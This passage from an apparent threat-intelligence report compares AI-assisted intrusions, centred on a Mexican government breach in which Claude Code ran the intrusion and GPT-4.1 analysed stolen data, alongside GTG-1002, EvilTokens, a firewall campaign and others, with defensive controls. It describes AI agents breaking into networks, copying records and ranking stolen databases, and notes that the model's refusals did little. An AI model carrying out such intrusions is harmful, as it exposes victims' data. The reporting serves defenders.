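| Watch for unusual commands, logins and database queries | SOCRadar | The operator copied records in bulk |
| Restrict and record what administrators can do | Portnox | The operator took control of Jalisco's servers |
| Monitor industrial networks and secure remote access to them | Dragos | Claude found a gateway to the Monterrey utility's industrial systems |

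Old systems are the hardest item on this list to fix because their makers no longer issue patches. SOCRadar names unsupported software as one of the factors that made the breach possible. A government office may have to keep such a system running for years because a public service depends on it. The realistic option is then to isolate it from the rest of the network.

The companies disagree about what should come after these basics. Dragos expects prevention alone to become less effective as AI models improve, and wants operators of industrial systems to invest in detecting and responding to intruders as well. It recommends the SANS Five Critical Controls, a short list of priorities for industrial security. SOCRadar puts more weight on the basics, which it thinks will limit such attacks more than waiting for AI companies to improve their guardrails. The Mexican case supports this view, since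 Claude's refusals achieved little.

Investing in recovery, as Gambit Security advises, would have helped if the operator had wiped the victims' systems, but it helps much less against theft. A tax authority can restore a deleted database from a backup and replace stolen passwords, but it can't make 195 million records private again once someone has copied them.

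## Has the same arrangement been seen in other attacks?

Many other attackers have used an AI agent to break into networks, and several have used models from more than one company. Far fewer have used one AI system for the live intrusion and another to analyse the data. The closest match is a campaign against firewalls that ran during the same weeks as the Mexican breach, before anyone had published an account of either.

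Check Point wrote in a May blog post that the arrangement was almost certainly being copied. An attacker has copied it only if they used different models for different jobs, so the table compares the main cases by what the AI did.

| Case | Live intrusion | Analysis of collected data | Models from several companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican breach, December 2025 to February 2026 | Mostly Claude Code | GPT-4.1 in bulk, Claude Code during sessions | Yes |
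| GTG-1002, espionage, September 2025 | Claude Code | Claude Code | None known |
| Bissa Scanner, mass break-ins, from September 2025 | Conventional software | Claude | No |
| Firewall campaign, January to February 2026 | Mostly scripts, many of them AI-written | Claude or DeepSeek; accounts differ | Yes |
| EvilTokens, email fraud, spring 2026 | No AI agent | Two Llama models | Yes |
| SHADOW-AETHER-064, Brazilian finance, April 2026 | An AI agent | The same agent, apparently | Unknown |
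| Hong Kong servers, June 2026 | Claude Code | DeepSeek | Perhaps only one model |
| Suspected ransomware operator, June 2026 | Claude Code | Claude Code | None reported |

### One agent for both jobs

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Check Point Research sees a "similar architecture" in the Mexican breach. The attacks are alike in that both operators used Claude Code inside victims' networks and had it keep notes on its progress.

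But GTG-1002 used Claude for the analysis too. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases, copied data and sorted it by its value to the spies. In Anthropic's example of such a job, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Several copies of Claude shared the tasks. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, so it can't rule out that the group also used another company's model. But the group would have had little need for one if Claude was already reading the stolen data.

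GTG-1002 also gave its agent more independence. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people mainly approving the important steps, whereas the operator in the Mexican breach typed about one prompt for every five commands.

In April 2026, Trend Micro found SHADOW-AETHER-064, a campaign against Brazilian financial organisations. An AI agent explored networks, collected passwords and copied data from databases. Some of the attack scripts contained reasoning about what to do next, which is good evidence that an agent wrote them during the attack. But Trend Micro couldn't identify the model, so it's unknown whether the attacker used one company's AI or two.

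Trend Micro says in its summary that this attacker and the Mexican operator adopted AI independently, but later in the report it calls their true relationship unknown. The company treats them as separate mainly because one worked in Portuguese and the other in Spanish. The two campaigns used many of the same hacking tools, but most of those are freely available, so the overlap is weak evidence of a connection.

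Gambit's later research is a better test because its analysts knew what the Mexican arrangement looked like. In August 2026 Gambit published a study of three unrelated attackers, none of whom repeated that arrangement. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* summarises the study.

A suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code in break-ins at six organisations in late June. Claude ran commands on the victims' systems, and when the operator asked which databases mattered most at one company, it ranked them. Claude therefore did both the intrusion and the analysis. It also made mistakes. At an Australian energy utility, it changed a firewall's settings and the firewall became unreachable, which risked exposing the intrusion.

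### Several models in one operation

EvilTokens, the criminal service that sells tools for email fraud, divides work between models most clearly. Two Llama models read the stolen emails and draft the fraudulent ones, while an OpenAI model translates for customers who can't read the original language. Check Point Research thinks the service's developers matched each model to its task, using a small, cheap one for the bulk reading. The operator in the Mexican breach may have chosen GPT-4.1 for a similar reason, but there is no direct evidence of that.

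EvilTokens resembles only the analytical half of the Mexican case. It gets into email accounts through fake login pages and has no equivalent of Claude Code moving through a network.

Bissa Scanner is also only a partial match. *Bissa Scanner Exposed*, The DFIR Report's original analysis of the platform, counts more than 900 successful break-ins. Conventional automated software carried them out, Claude only supported the work, and no other company's model was involved.

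The credentials the Bissa operator stole may do more to spread the use of several models. The largest category was AI access keys, which were for services from at least nine providers. Check Point Research expects criminals to use such keys in later attacks. Someone with a collection like this could try several companies' models at other people's expense, and the companies would see the activity under legitimate customers' names.

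Another attacker in Gambit's August study used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build the main program for finding credentials that organisations had accidentally exposed online. The operation gathered 2,975 working keys and credentials from 1,742 machines in about seven weeks, according to Help Net Security. The tools came from the same two companies as in Mexico, but both were used to write code. The last attacker in the study hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency and used a DeepSeek model for advice on running them. This is a little like GPT-4.1's advisory role, but automated software carried out the attacks.

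Reports of attacks using several models have continued since the summer. Fadilpašić's (2026) *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* describes an inexperienced attacker who used the two agents to breach 14 companies. In October, The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reported on the group CyberCartel, which the security start-up Straiker had investigated. The group's agents used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among others, against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America.

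The same month, the security company CrowdStrike described four groups that had used Claude and DeepSeek models between May and August. One group, working in Spanish and English, compromised at least 15 organisations in an attack on Argentine healthcare, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED article.

An attacker who sets up several AI models may not give each its own job. In a case Unit 42 reported, a Chinese-speaking attacker had set up AI tools from several companies but seems to have been trying most of them out. A single agent running on DeepSeek did the documented autonomous work. Its attacks failed, and the attacker took data from three organisations manually.

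### The two closest matches

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) says the attacker used AI services from at least two companies "in complementary roles". One service wrote tools, planned attacks and helped with everyday operations. The attacker used the other for help moving through a particular victim's network. In one instance, the attacker gave it a full description of the network, including working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach more systems.

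This is very like Bloomberg's first account of the Mexican operator consulting ChatGPT, and less like the automated bulk analysis in the later accounts.

Other researchers identified the two models as Claude and DeepSeek, but summaries of their work disagree on what each model did. According to Cyber Security News (2026), DeepSeek turned reconnaissance data into attack plans, Claude carried out vulnerability assessments, and a program fed the network data to both. If that is right, the campaign came close to the two-AI workflow. But Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600 Fortinet devices* says the attacker used DeepSeek to create scripts for exploring networks and extracting the firewalls' settings, which would be programming rather than analysis.

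The firewall campaign ended six days before Gambit's first post about Mexico, so press coverage can't have inspired it. The two operators could have picked up the idea from a common source, such as a criminal forum, but they may well have arrived at it separately, since it is fairly obvious to use a second model when the first is stuck or when there is a lot of data to read.

The other close match dates from June 2026, when the security company Hunt.io examined a group of servers in Hong Kong. The attackers, who wrote their notes in Chinese, had broken into systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan. The company's report, *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), says Claude Code carried out the work while DeepSeek did the reasoning. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* also describes a split between the two models.

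The Hong Kong attack may have involved only one model. Hunt.io calls DeepSeek the "underlying reasoning model", which suggests that it had replaced Claude inside Claude Code. Even if there were two models, one did the thinking and the other did the acting, which is a different division of work from the one in the Mexican breach.

### Later attacks in Mexico

In April 2026, an attacker broke into a transport organisation in a campaign that also affected Mexican federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42 tracks the campaign as CL-CRI-1131. CloudSEK had already described it in June as Operation Escaneo, after finding one of the attacker's servers early in the year. CloudSEK reports that the attacker took more than 1.3 million personal records from one transport provider.

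Unit 42 discusses the campaign alongside Gambit's report, but doesn't describe the same workflow, in which one model carried out the intrusion while another analysed the data. The published evidence of AI use is also much weaker than in Gambit's report. One of the attacker's servers hosted a chat page that can connect to several models, and Unit 42 thought the attacker's repeatedly corrected scripts looked like the product of a language model, though people also write scripts by trial and error.

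It is also unclear whether this was a new attacker. CloudSEK attributes Operation Escaneo with medium confidence to MexicanMafia, also known as Pancho Villa, which has claimed attacks on Mexican institutions since 2024. It notes that the breach Gambit documented has not been linked to that group, but also says, with high confidence, that the attacker it studied is "following the same footsteps". That could mean deliberate imitation or just similar methods and victims. Unit 42 doesn't say the two operators are the same.

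There are some reasons to suspect that the same operator ran both campaigns. In both, the attacker worked in Spanish and went after Mexican tax and water bodies. Unit 42 also dates one of the later campaign's new servers to 27 February, three days after Gambit's first post, when an operator whose files had just been exposed might have wanted a replacement. But CloudSEK dates some of the later campaign's activity to 2025, so the campaign did not start with that server.

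MexicanMafia has behaved differently in the past from the operator in Gambit's case. The group has offered stolen databases for sale for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and it defaced the Oaxaca state government's website after officials denied a breach. The operator has made no known sale or public claim, even though three of the victims denied being breached. This difference matters only if CloudSEK has identified the right group.

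If the same operator carried out both attacks, Operation Escaneo is not evidence that others are copying the method. If someone else learned from the earlier breach, it could be an example of imitation, but researchers would still have to show that the attacker copied the division of work and not just the choice of victims.

Unit 42 describes a campaign in Brazil that shares relay servers with CL-CRI-1131, yet presents the groups behind the two as adopting AI independently. Both groups may have rented the servers from the same service, but the overlap makes it harder to be sure that the groups are unconnected. The Brazilian campaign is probably SHADOW-AETHER-064 under another name, because Unit 42 and Trend Micro both describe the ninth version of the same custom tool. If so, counting it twice would exaggerate the trend.

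### What is spreading?

The evidence is strongest for the use of AI agents in live intrusions. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the operating model it had documented in GTG-1002 had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". Its examples include Russian spies whose AI agents rebuilt their malware whenever security products detected it. In another of its examples, an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, took login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

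Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse, so the rate of growth is unknown. But Gambit, Trend Micro and CrowdStrike have all found different attackers using agents, so the evidence for the trend doesn't depend on Anthropic's selection. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of attackers' prompt logs, found that novices had limited success while advanced users built far more capable tools.

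More attackers also seem to be using models from several companies, though some of the reports give little detail on what each model did. There is only weak evidence that the two-AI workflow is spreading. The firewall campaign may be a second example, but it happened at the same time as the Mexican breach, and none of the later cases clearly divides the work between two models in the same way.

Some examples may have gone unnoticed, because researchers found the firewall campaign, the Hong Kong servers and CrowdStrike's four groups only after the attackers had left servers open. Attackers may also have less reason to combine two systems now, since GTG-1002 and the suspected ransomware operator each used Claude alone for both intrusion and analysis.
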